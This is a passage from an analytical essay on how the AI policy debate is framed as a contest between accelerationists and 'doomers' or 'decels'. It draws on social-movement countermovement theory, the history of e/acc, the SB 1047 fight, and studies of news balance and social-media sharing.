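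That is a serious objection to a rule covering all technology. It is weaker against the letter's proposal, which would have paused only the training of models above a certain level while work to improve the others continued. A hospital could have gone on using GPT-4. But a stronger model might have saved some patients sooner, and the letter includes no assessment of that harm. Andreessen may have dealt with such questions elsewhere. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) notes that he had already published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" in June.

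### Questions that a speed scale leaves out

The letter and the manifesto also contain opinions that have little to do with speed. Andreessen counts monopolies and cartels among his enemies. He claims that inventors keep only about 2% of the economic value they create while the rest goes to society, and he opposes a universal basic income. The letter calls for institutions that can cope with economic disruption. The words "accelerationist" and "doomer" convey none of these views about who should control technology and who should benefit from it. Two people could both want AI as fast as possible but disagree about whether a public body or private companies should own it. Neither text discusses whether companies should let anyone download their models, which Buterin considers central.

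The letter gives present harms a little more attention. Its first citation is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who are known for studying the harms of existing AI. Even so, the letter drew some of its harshest criticism from researchers in that field, who said it gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored damage the AI industry was already causing.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) uses this dispute to introduce an older division, between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In the stereotype, ethics researchers criticize present harms, see the causes as social and dismiss much of the excitement about AI as hype, while safety researchers care about human extinction, see the problem as technical and believe the hype. The names also cause trouble, because if "safety" refers only to extinction, a biased policing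 system that sends people to jail is not a safety problem.

Bristow and colleagues find real differences behind the stereotype. The deepest may be over how likely AI is to escape human control, because that affects how urgent the issue seems and where funding should go. But people in both groups want strong regulation, support many of the same policies and think companies rarely take responsibility seriously. Many others fit neither description, including open-source developers, security professionals and supporters of d/acc.

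The accelerate-or-decelerate frame now puts ethics and safety researchers, who were opponents in the older dispute, mostly on the same side, as people who want restrictions. Andreessen had already grouped them together in 2023, when he listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" as names for a single campaign against technology. So a researcher's camp depends partly on which question people are arguing about.

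Bristow and colleagues fear that when people sort themselves into two groups, they stereotype each other more and hear less from people whose views cut across the divide. They think this is already why fair global access to advanced AI gets too little attention. In *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural (Extended Abstract)*, they write that their lessons also apply to the tension between e/acc and more cautious positions, but they do not test this. The paper relies heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and some references are withheld to protect individuals, so readers cannot check all of it. It is good evidence that the division between AI ethics and AI safety misdescribes people, but only suggestive evidence of how the division affects the debate.

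### One text from each of three groups

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three groups using one text for each: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity; Andreessen's manifesto; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms. They asked of each text what society will look like, who wins and who loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and whether people can still change its course.

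MIRI's researchers want an international "off switch" for AI development, while Andreessen wants governments not to interfere. DAIR's researchers want technology to follow the needs of communities, and people to be able to refuse harmful systems even when engineers know how to build them. That position is hard to place on a scale from accelerate to decelerate, because a DAIR researcher could welcome one system right away and reject another permanently.

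Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each of the three groups presents the future as largely fixed unless people adopt its remedy, and that such stories can narrow the policies governments consider. The first claim stretches the idea of a fixed future. Someone who warns of disaster unless governments act believes that governments can prevent it. If that counts as determinism, so does a warning that a bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also classify DAIR's researchers as partly deterministic, even though those researchers explicitly reject the idea that AI's course is inevitable.

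The second part remains a hypothesis. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their work a snapshot and say they have not shown how these ideas reach policymakers. A single manifesto may also represent its group poorly, especially for the accelerationists, who have few formal organisations to speak for them.

### Whether another reader would find the same frame

Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in a text whose authors reject it, so frame analysts may be finding what they are looking for. In *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, Benford (1997) made a similar complaint about a method he had helped develop. He argued that researchers tended to start with a successful campaign, look back at what the activists had said and assume that their framing had caused the success. They rarely studied campaigns whose framing had failed. They had also named dozens of frames, including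 a "wild boys frame" and a "feuding neighbors frame", without learning much about how framing works.

Benford recalled that in 1975 William Gamson proposed testing a method by asking whether one could teach it to a "conscientious clod". If only gifted people can use a method, nobody can easily check their results. Gamson and Andre Modigliani later sorted arguments about nuclear power into "interpretive packages".

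Mendelsohn, Vijan and colleagues (2024) came close to passing that test in *Framing Social Movements on Social Media*. They turned the three framing tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this message assign blame for a societal problem?", and applied them to Twitter posts about guns, immigration and LGBTQ rights. One of the researchers and an undergraduate assistant labelled batches of 150 posts separately, then met to settle their disagreements and clarify the rules. After five rounds they agreed well enough to work alone, and they continued until they had labelled 6,000 posts. They found none of the three tasks in about 19% of the relevant posts, so the method can give a negative result.

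They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for lucky matches:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each decide that 20 out of 100 sentences assign blame, and they disagree on 8 sentences. They agree on the other 92, but partly because both usually answer no. By chance alone they would disagree on about 32 sentences, so alpha is 1 − 8/32, or 0.75.

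Mendelsohn and colleagues reached agreement of at least 0.75 in every category except counterframing, or explicitly challenging the other side's arguments, where they reached 0.66. Careful readers could similarly disagree about whether Andreessen's attack on the Precautionary Principle answers the letter's condition.

One coder compared the letter and the manifesto on three points, which anyone can check against the texts. Both treat the speed of AI as something people should change. Only the manifesto describes opponents as a camp that wants the wrong speed, and only the letter says when a different speed would be right. On this evidence, the letter put speed at the centre of the argument, and Andreessen turned it into a contest between two sides.

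This does not show how many people see the dispute that way. Entman warns that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers. The number of camps also depends on which texts are chosen. Comparing one text from each of two camps will produce two, and Oldenburg and Papyshev, who picked three groups, found three. Adding Buterin's essay, published a month after the manifesto, would give the table a third column, with "build defences first" as the remedy.

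## How a movement provokes a countermovement

Andreessen published his manifesto seven months after the pause letter, so it looks like a reply. Sociologists have studied such replies since about 1980, mostly in American disputes over abortion, guns and the environment. Their theory of countermovements fits the AI dispute fairly well from 2023 onwards, but less well in 2022, when e/acc began.

### When a countermovement forms

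In 1980 Mottl defined countermovements as movements that aim to resist or reverse a social change. In Mottl's account, opponents first resist through elections and from inside institutions. They protest openly if the change begins to look inevitable, and become militant if protest fails. If they succeed, they return to working within institutions. *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus 2011), a Czech review of the field, reports the sociologist Clarence Lo's objection that many countermovements want changes of their own, and that Mottl's definition is so broad that it would include environmentalists who oppose air pollution.

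In 1987 Mayer Zald and Bert Useem described a movement and its countermovement as only loosely connected. Opponents come and go, and each side may campaign in places where the other is absent. Countermovements also tend to find rich sponsors early. Corporate sponsors usually prefer polite tactics because they answer to shareholders, but a decentralised group can be ruder if its backers don't publicly associate with it.

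David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg set out three conditions for a countermovement in 1996:

- *The movement shows signs of success.* It wins press coverage, gets its issue onto the political agenda or influences laws. A crushing victory may provoke little resistance, because opponents see no hope of reversing it.
- *Its goals threaten somebody's interests.* A campaign about freedom or prosperity alarms more people than a campaign to protect one stretch of forest.
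- *Political allies are available.* Powerful people decide that backing the opposition could turn things around.

Wealthy allies can't always create a countermovement. The American tobacco industry tried to organize one against restrictions on smoking in public, but many smokers supported the restrictions, and opposition from citizens stayed weak and scattered.

### How each side's gains recruit for the other

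Staggenborg (2024), in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, follows one such pair of movements over fifty years. The Supreme Court's 1973 decision to legalise abortion nationwide energised its opponents. They failed to get a constitutional amendment through Congress, then turned to state legislatures, courts and the streets outside clinics. Supporters of abortion rights followed them to each place, and volunteers escorted women past clinic blockades.

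In 1992 the US Supreme Court kept the right to abortion but allowed restrictions such as a 24-hour wait. Both sides "eagerly declared themselves the losers", as Staggenborg puts it, because a threat brings in supporters. After the court removed the right in 2022, abortion-rights campaigners won referendums even in conservative Kansas, while their opponents argued about what to do next.

Meyer and Staggenborg (2008), in *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics*, divide a movement's strategy into arenas, tactics and demands. According to Vidomus, they found that the stronger side at any moment largely decides what the conflict is about and how people frame it. When neither side is winning, each side makes its arguments more independently of the other.

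The review also reports Tina Fetner's finding that attacks by a countermovement help the original movement recruit, but mainly on the issue under attack. Activists struggle to use the extra attention for anything else on their agenda. If AI politics works the same way, a campaign against "decels" would draw attention to the speed of AI development and do little for people who want to talk about testing or liability.

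### The origin of e/acc

In May 2022, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos wrote, "Introducing effective accelerationism". According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, some of his peers approved and several asked what e/acc was. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the earliest known references to 31 May and 1 June. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and the pause letter appeared four months after that.

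The founders were reacting to effective altruism (EA). In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (diyhpl.us, 2023), an unofficial transcript of an online conversation with Andreessen, Jezos recalled that he and his friends had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," he said. His co-founder, bayeslord, remembered late-night talks with five, ten or perhaps twenty listeners. He had also worried that Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who then funded EA causes, was gaining political influence, and that strict controls on technology might follow.

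On 10 July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, in which they argue that markets find good uses for a new technology better than any central authority can. They rely on Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, which holds that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose two products of quality 1 and 3 start with equal market shares, and each then grows in proportion to its quality. The better product ends up with three quarters of the market, and average quality rises from 2 to 2.5. If both products had a quality of 2, the average would not rise at all. They argue that regulation slows progress by making products more alike.

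The argument works only if the worst a bad product can do is lose customers. If one product can destroy the whole market, variety also raises the chance of an irreversible loss. Jezos conceded in the 2023 conversation that more variance brings "more potential for downside". A person with a conditional position could accept Fisher's theorem and still exclude only the AI models that fail a safety test.

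Jezos ruled out that compromise by claiming that slowing technology and controlling it "are the same goal". But somebody has to run a safety test and enforce the result. By his reasoning, that person is seeking control and is therefore a decelerationist, even if she expects nearly every model to pass. The founders thus merged the question of who should govern AI with the question of how fast it should advance. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which is critical of e/acc, separates these questions. It objects less to e/acc's faith in technology than to its faith that markets will guide it.

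### Who first said "decel" and "doomer"

Both words, or the words they come from, are older than the dispute over AI. "Doomer" was internet slang in the 2000s for people who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation. wiki.neonvagabond.xyz's *decelerationist* quotes a 2014 book that uses "decelerationists" for people who hoped to slow economic life through local democracy.

It is unknown who coined the short form "decel". In July 2022 Jezos and bayeslord wrote of "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists", where AGI means AI that matches people at most tasks. WordToolSet's *Decel* quotes a journalist who says e/acc posters opposed "decels" from that summer, but the journalist may have applied a later word to earlier events. The word does appear in the transcript of the conversation with Andreessen, dated 3 March 2023. The participants also said "doomerpilled" and "doomercel", and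 nobody asked what the words meant. Andreessen called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" but wasn't sure he fully belonged to e/acc.

Investors spread the vocabulary over the following months. Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles, and Joe Lonsdale praised the movement as a "cultural counterforce" to doomers. By 20 November 2023, TechCrunch had used "doomers" and "decels" in a headline. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) cites the article.

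Stephen Kent, a sociologist whose work Vidomus reviews, regarded labelling as the most common way to deprive an opponent of resources. A group that outsiders consider respectable can raise money and recruit, so its enemies try to make it seem less respectable. The label "decel" could make it harder for a start-up founder who favours safety tests to attract investors. Labelling people too broadly can also backfire. When American campaigners against domestic violence began to treat every man in a divorce case as a potential abuser, they gave fathers' rights groups a grievance to organise around.

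Effective altruists replied in kind. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on their forum, one writer argued that something is not good just because the universe tends towards it, and called Jezos's philosophy "weak and cowardly".

### From the pause letter to the OpenAI board crisis

The safety movement had its clearest successes in 2023. The pause letter made headlines around the world in March, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction in May, and the British government held an AI Safety Summit in November. E/acc grew in the same months. According to Studio Dirt, Jezos had about 67,100 followers by December, when Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist with an AI hardware start-up.

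This fits Meyer and Staggenborg's condition about success, but the timing is weak evidence because ChatGPT was spreading in the same period and drew attention to every opinion about AI. A weekly count of new e/acc accounts would help, since a jump in growth after the letter would be harder to attribute to ChatGPT.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators took the dismissal for a coup by doomers. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, "effective accelerationism" entered mainstream conversation with these events.

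Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the company's summary, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI paid for that review, and worries about safety may have made the directors less willing to trust Altman. Still, a dispute that was mostly about honesty, and may never have been about speed, became the best-known battle between accelerationists and decels. Accelerationists could see the outcome as a victory and safety advocates could see it as a defeat.

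### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill set no limit on how fast a company could improve its models, as long as it met these conditions.

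SB 1047 also threatened established interests more directly than any open letter could. *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions*, a study of groups that opposed climate policy between 1990 and 2018, argues that government action provokes opposition more effectively than activists do, because a law imposes costs and gives opponents a target. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm all opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it.

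Each side copied the other's methods. Start-up founders signed a letter against the bill, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed one in favour. The dispute had moved from Twitter to a state legislature. Meyer and Staggenborg would expect this in a federal country, where a movement blocked in one government can try another.

Legislators still bargained over details during the two-sided contest. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed this conditional proposal while the labels were in wide use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it covered models based on their size, regardless of their use, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.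 Someone who wanted stricter rules could have made the same objection. Heavy lobbying may have influenced Newsom more than his public reasons suggest.

After the defeat, Wiener introduced a milder bill in 2025, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Newsom signed it. In July of that year, opponents of regulation tried to get Congress to block state AI laws, but the Senate rejected this by 99 votes to 1. The threat to state laws had united senators who agreed on little else about AI.

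### The change of official language in 2025

Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he wanted to talk about opportunity instead. The hosts had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

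In Mottl's terms, this looks like a countermovement returning to institutions after a success. David Sacks was by then advising the White House on AI. But a new president had taken office in January, and that same month the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that made American officials fear losing their lead. Either event could have changed the language without e/acc's influence. The work also changed less than the names did. The renamed American centre still had to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so counting only uses of the word "safety" would exaggerate the change in policy.

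### Where the theory fits badly

E/acc appeared before the pause letter and before any law that would have restrained AI companies. The theory still fits if the original movement is effective altruism, which by 2022 had money, researchers inside AI companies and a billionaire with political ambitions. That is a reasonable account of what e/acc's founders said they feared, but it stretches "signs of success" to include things most of the public had never heard of.

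In *Protest and Political Opportunities* (2004), David Meyer quotes his earlier warning that the idea of political opportunity could become "a sponge" that soaks up everything around a movement. If money, press coverage and a rumour of regulation all count as success, nearly every movement counts as successful, including those that never provoked a countermovement. A fair test would compare AI with technologies whose critics had similar money and attention but met no organised resistance.

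Mottl also expected movements to challenge people above them in society and countermovements to defend those people, but in AI both sides have powerful backers. Billionaires finance safety research, and former OpenAI employees with safety concerns founded Anthropic. OpenAI's Altman signed the extinction statement, but his company opposed SB 1047. Accelerationists see themselves as the challengers. Andreessen said in the 2023 conversation that for fifty years people who fought progress had received the moral credit. This fits the argument of the sociologist Samuel Peleg, who studied two evenly matched Israeli movements, that the roles of movement and countermovement shift with circumstances. He thought researchers should judge groups by what they do.

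Political allies arrived after the founders had a name and a set of principles, and they didn't all come from one party. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes a post in which Tan called himself a moderate Democrat and e/acc nonpartisan. Andreessen, who published a list of patron saints, did not keep the discreet distance that Zald and Useem expected of a sponsor.

### A movement or a lobbying campaign

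Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, thinks e/acc puts a "thin philosophical veneer" on the technology industry's old impulses. On this account, companies and investors wanted to avoid regulation, and the memes gave them a more attractive reason than profit. Verdon had a business interest from early on. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he says the principles were written around the time he was founding his company. He also says culture influences which technology people buy and vote for.

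A lobbying campaign and a movement should leave different evidence. Payments from companies to the first e/acc accounts in 2022 would strongly support White's view. The founders say e/acc began with a handful of people talking at three in the morning, which suggests a movement. But founders tend to remember their beginnings as humble, so their account is weaker evidence.

Researchers could also look for cases where e/acc supporters wanted something the industry did not. In the 2023 conversation, one participant was delighted that a model's weights had leaked and wanted more leaks. A company that sells access to a secret model would oppose this, but an investor in start-ups that could build on the leaked model for free might welcome it. The example therefore distinguishes e/acc from the large AI companies better than from venture capital.

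The timing of e/acc activity would provide another test. Lobbyists work when a bill is under consideration, whereas volunteers also respond to dramatic events. In the American gun dispute, *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* found that the gun-rights side's financial advantages made it much less dependent on events that attract attention. If e/acc activity surged when OpenAI fired Altman and faded during the fight over SB 1047, e/acc was probably a movement of enthusiasts. A steady rise with each new bill would suggest paid organisers.

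The available evidence suggests that enthusiasts started e/acc and supplied its vocabulary, while companies, investors and established politicians did most of the visible work against SB 1047. The industry could probably have fought that bill without the word "decel", as other industries have fought regulation for a century. White makes the same charge against effective altruism, and researchers could ask the same questions about the safety side, starting with how many of its campaigners would continue without donors' money.

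## How news and social media spread the two labels

In an NPR story about fears that AI could escape human control, Kaste (2025) reported that some "AI Doomers" wanted to slow its development. By then the word had spread from e/acc supporters on Twitter to public radio reporters, who don't share the supporters' motive for using it. An interviewee told TechTarget that e/acc supporters say "doomer" to dismiss people who worry about AI, and called the word "basically a group signifier".

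Research on journalism and social media suggests three reasons why labels like these spread. Reporters tend to quote people with opposing views, users share posts about their opponents, and stories about conflict make readers think the two sides are further apart than they are. The evidence for all three comes mainly from studies of climate change and American party politics, and researchers have measured much less about AI.

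### Why reporters quote opposites

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined news stories about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. The researchers took every sixth story, 636 in all, and recorded how each covered whether humans were warming the planet and what governments should do about it.

Of the 340 stories that discussed human causes, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contributed to warming and the view that nature alone explained it. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised human causes, and this coverage was closest to what scientists thought. Most stories in 1988 and 1989 emphasised human causes. Equal treatment became common in 1990, as a small group of sceptics gained publicity and government officials replaced scientists as the most quoted sources.

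Reporters could write this way without disliking climate science. Political reporters commonly look for the most widespread or most vocal positions and present "both sides". A reporter who lacks the time or expertise to check a scientific claim can quote somebody who disputes it instead. Boykoff and Boykoff add in a footnote that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal time favours people with simple messages. This would disadvantage many positions on AI, such as Buterin's soft pause, which takes him several paragraphs to explain, while a campaigner can just say "slow down".

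Critics call the climate coverage *false balance* because a small minority of experts got about half the attention. Experts do disagree about how fast AI should advance, so a reporter who quotes an accelerationist and a pause campaigner may not be exaggerating anyone's support, but could leave out other views. Suppose that 15 out of 100 AI researchers want full speed, 15 want to stop, and 70 want to continue only if their models pass certain tests. A story that quotes only one researcher from each end would represent the two smaller groups equally but omit the majority's view.

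Of the 367 climate stories that discussed what to do, 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious, voluntary measures and urgent, mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff also counted this as bias, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) objects that they confused scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The criticism is fair, because the physics that explains warming doesn't determine how much people should pay to prevent it. Decisions about how fast to develop AI also depend on how much risk people will accept in exchange for cures or wealth, so even if experts agreed completely about the dangers, people could still reasonably favor different policies.

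Boykoff and Boykoff also sorted every policy story on one scale, from voluntary to mandatory, so we can't tell from their figures whether reporters ignored proposals that didn't fit on it. A study that sorted AI policy stories on a scale from slow to fast would have the same problem.

News outlets can move away from pairing opposing views. According to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*, Maxwell Boykoff later found that equal treatment had declined in the same newspapers by 2005 and 2006, and their coverage no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

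Examples of pairing are easy to find in AI coverage. Prospect wrote that a debate between "two rival schools of thought", the doomers and the accelerationists, appeared to be at the centre of OpenAI's boardroom crisis. WilmerHale's review did not support that account. But nobody seems to have sampled AI stories as systematically as Boykoff and Boykoff sampled climate stories, so it is unclear how common such coverage is.

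### Why posts about opponents spread

*Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) examined 563,312 social media messages about three divisive political issues. Each additional word expressing both a moral judgement and an emotion was associated with about 20% more sharing. Andreessen's description of preventable deaths as murder is an example of such language. The effect was stronger among people on the same political side than between liberals and conservatives, so a message that excites one camp may hardly reach the other.

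Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, tested whether such a result could be an accident of the method. They counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in messages and found that this number also predicted sharing in four of their six datasets, although the letters presumably don't cause people to share. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues repeated the original study with 849,266 messages, after publicly registering their plan. From all the available evidence, they estimated about 13% more sharing per word, with a margin of error from 6% to 20%. The effect is probably real but smaller than it first appeared. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

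Mentioning opponents seems to increase sharing more than moral language does. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. It counted words that referred to liberals or conservatives, including the names of well-known politicians. Each word about the other side raised the odds of sharing by about 67%, compared with 5–17% for each moral-emotional word. Words about a politician's own side sometimes reduced sharing. Posts about opponents also attracted many more "angry" and "haha" reactions.

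If posts about AI followed the same pattern, a post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get about 167 if it mentioned opponents once and about 279 if it mentioned them twice. People would then get more attention by complaining about decels than by proposing a more reliable safety test. Nobody appears to have tested this with the words "decel", "doomer" or "accelerationist".

The effect is probably smaller for AI, because American parties have millions of loyal supporters, while far fewer people think of themselves as accelerationists. The 67% figure also doesn't measure hostility directly. One of the most shared posts from the liberal news organisations simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. Rathje and colleagues counted his name as a reference to the other side, but many people probably shared the post because it was important news.

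The effect also depends on the subject and the moment. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* examined tweets mentioning research articles about the disease. Each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no significant difference. Posts about an AI-designed medicine might spread like these tweets, while posts about SB 1047 might spread more like posts about party politics. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers the weeks around Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, both in July 2024. Hostility towards opponents was usually the best predictor of engagement, but expressions of solidarity became a much stronger predictor immediately after these events.

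Social media may also change how people write. Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged* describes a study in which Brady's team found that users learned to express more outrage over time, and that most of those who did were political moderates. If the same happens in arguments about AI, people between the two camps might start to sound as if they belong to one. They could do so while keeping their opinions, so a researcher who judged people only by their tone would overestimate how many had joined a camp.

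Most of this evidence is correlational. Rathje and colleagues mention an experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a while became less polarized on policy issues. They also point out that polarization has grown most among older people, who are the least likely to use social media. Platforms probably contribute to polarization, but they can't be the whole explanation.

### How far apart readers think the camps are

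In *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?*, the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra (2016) tested how stories about conflict affect readers. Reading that voters were deeply polarized led Americans to exaggerate how far apart ordinary voters were and to dislike the opposing party more, but it also moved their own opinions towards the middle.

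The stories therefore increased perceived and affective polarization while reducing issue polarization. People who read about "warring camps" in AI might likewise come to prefer a compromise, such as continuing development only if a model passes a test, while believing that hardly anyone else would accept it. Support for conditional positions could then grow unnoticed, and legislators who made the same mistake might not propose a conditional law.

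Nobody has shown that coverage of AI has this effect. A researcher could test this by giving two groups of readers the same story about the pace of AI development, except that only one version uses the words "doomer" and "accelerationist", then asking both groups what they want and what they think other people want. The effect could be larger than in party politics, because most readers know little about the AI camps except what reporters tell them, or smaller, because few readers feel loyal to either camp.

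### What researchers have measured about AI

The largest relevant study, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), covers a much wider argument than the one about how fast to develop AI. It draws on 371,312 English-language newspaper articles published between January 2018 and June 2024, 1,391,195 tweets posted by verified accounts up to April 2023, and 57 interviews with 44 people who worked in AI.

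To find common topics in the articles and tweets, they used a program that represents each word as a point in space, with words that appear in similar contexts close together. They then looked for clusters of words and labelled each one, for example "Surveillance" or "Job Replacement". In the newspapers, the words closest to the centre of the "OpenAI" cluster included "ousted" and "Altman", which suggests that the boardroom crisis took up a good part of the coverage of the company. Another cluster was called "Acceleration", but its closest words included "postpandemic" and had no obvious connection with e/acc.

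From the clusters and interviews together, Anthis and colleagues identified three main debates about AI:

- *Method* is about whether developers should build AI from rules written by experts or let it learn from enormous amounts of data.
- *Mind* is about whether AI is a tool or something more like a coworker.
- *Morality* is about how people should use AI, and especially whether to speed up or slow down its development.

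A person's view in one debate does not determine their view in another. Some interviewees called AI a mere tool, and a person who believes that could want to develop it quickly because tools are useful or slowly because people misuse them. One interviewee, whom Anthis and colleagues call Raymond, thought AI could pull humanity out of a "downward spiral", but also wanted it to be able to refuse harmful orders. Another, Erik, had blocked his own company from automating a university's scholarship decisions for a government. He objected to one use of AI, and we can infer little from that about how fast he thinks AI should advance.

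On speed, however, the interviews support the two-sided picture. People who discussed moral issues tended to emphasise either the benefits of AI or its risks, rarely both. Some who favoured faster development thought ethical questions were already settled or not their concern. If people inside the industry talk like this, reporters may be describing an existing division as well as inventing one.

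Anthis and colleagues recruited AI workers through LinkedIn and did not try to make the sample representative. Half of the workers lived in the United States. One researcher coded all the interviews. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2023, so they can't show what people in the industry thought by the time of the 2026 petition.

Anthis and colleagues also suspect that warnings about AI lose their recommendations as they spread. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may become "Superintelligence is coming", which can excite investors and speed up development. They mention that Altman credited Yudkowsky, who has campaigned for years against building superintelligence, with a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. The pause letter's condition could get lost in the same way. But Anthis and colleagues state that they did not measure how frames affect AI development.

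An earlier study by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, summarised in the University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), sorted news about AI into four narratives. One warns that AI could escape human control, another is effective accelerationism, and a third is about immediate harms such as deepfakes. Anthis and colleagues report that the fourth is called "balanced risks". These categories are better than a division into doomers and accelerationists, but they don't show how much attention conditional positions get. An article proposing that developers stop after a failed test and an article that proposes nothing might both count as "balanced risks".

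According to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), news organisations pay most attention to socioeconomic and environmental risks. In the United States, right-leaning outlets emphasise malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones emphasise socioeconomic and environmental harm. American coverage is therefore already divided along party lines over which risks matter. Someone worried about terrorists using AI and someone worried about the power stations it needs could both want AI to slow down without believing that it will end in catastrophe.

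Critics of the pause letter feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that it did not, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their study is the closest existing test of crowding out in the AI debate, but it concerned which risks people worry about. A person could keep worrying about deepfakes and still stop supporting a conditional law because it had become associated with doomers.

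Nobody seems to have published a count of how often reporters or social media users have written "doomer", "decel" or "accelerationist" over time. The tweets in *Method, Mind, and Morality* end seven months before OpenAI fired Altman, so they miss the period when e/acc became widely known. Without such a count, nobody can check whether conditional proposals received less coverage as the labels became more common.

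### Coverage that describes more than two camps

From the beginning, journalists have also described the dispute as having more than two sides. Semafor wrote in March 2023 that the argument over AI's harms had divided the industry into "various factions", and *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions* appeared that September. Justen first presented his guide to the AI "tribes" as a talk for journalists about to start covering AI. He discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder in the debate he describes. In September 2026 McQue's guide for NPR described many camps, though NPR had used "doomers" in a headline a year earlier.

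These guides show that some coverage does not use the accelerate-or-decelerate frame. They are weaker evidence about ordinary news, because people write guides partly to correct what they see as a common mistake, and a guide has more room for unusual positions than a short report on a lawsuit or a vote. AFP's guide still divided people into doomers and boosters.

The forum post *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* explains why a debate with several camps can look as if it has only two. The post describes doomers, boosters and "realists", who focus on the present. Doomers and realists agree that AI poses serious risks, which boosters play down. Realists and boosters agree that extinction is not an urgent concern. Boosters and doomers agree that AI is improving extremely fast, which realists deny. A reporter who covers any one of these arguments will correctly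 find two sides, but the members of each side change from one argument to the next. If the reporter uses the same two labels for all three arguments, the realists will end up in the wrong camp at least once.

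## How parties and campaign money take up the labels

Few voters have worked out for themselves how fast AI should advance. Many will follow signals from a politician they already trust, which political scientists call *elite cues*. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) describes how people receive messages from politicians and other prominent figures, reject those that clash with their existing loyalties, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. People who follow politics closely receive more messages and can more easily tell which come from their own side.

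When party leaders agree on an issue, people in both parties who follow politics closely move towards the shared view, and when leaders disagree, these people's views move apart. Early in the Vietnam War, when leaders of both American parties backed it, liberals and conservatives were both more likely to support it the more closely they followed politics. After prominent liberals turned against the war, liberals who followed politics closely did too.

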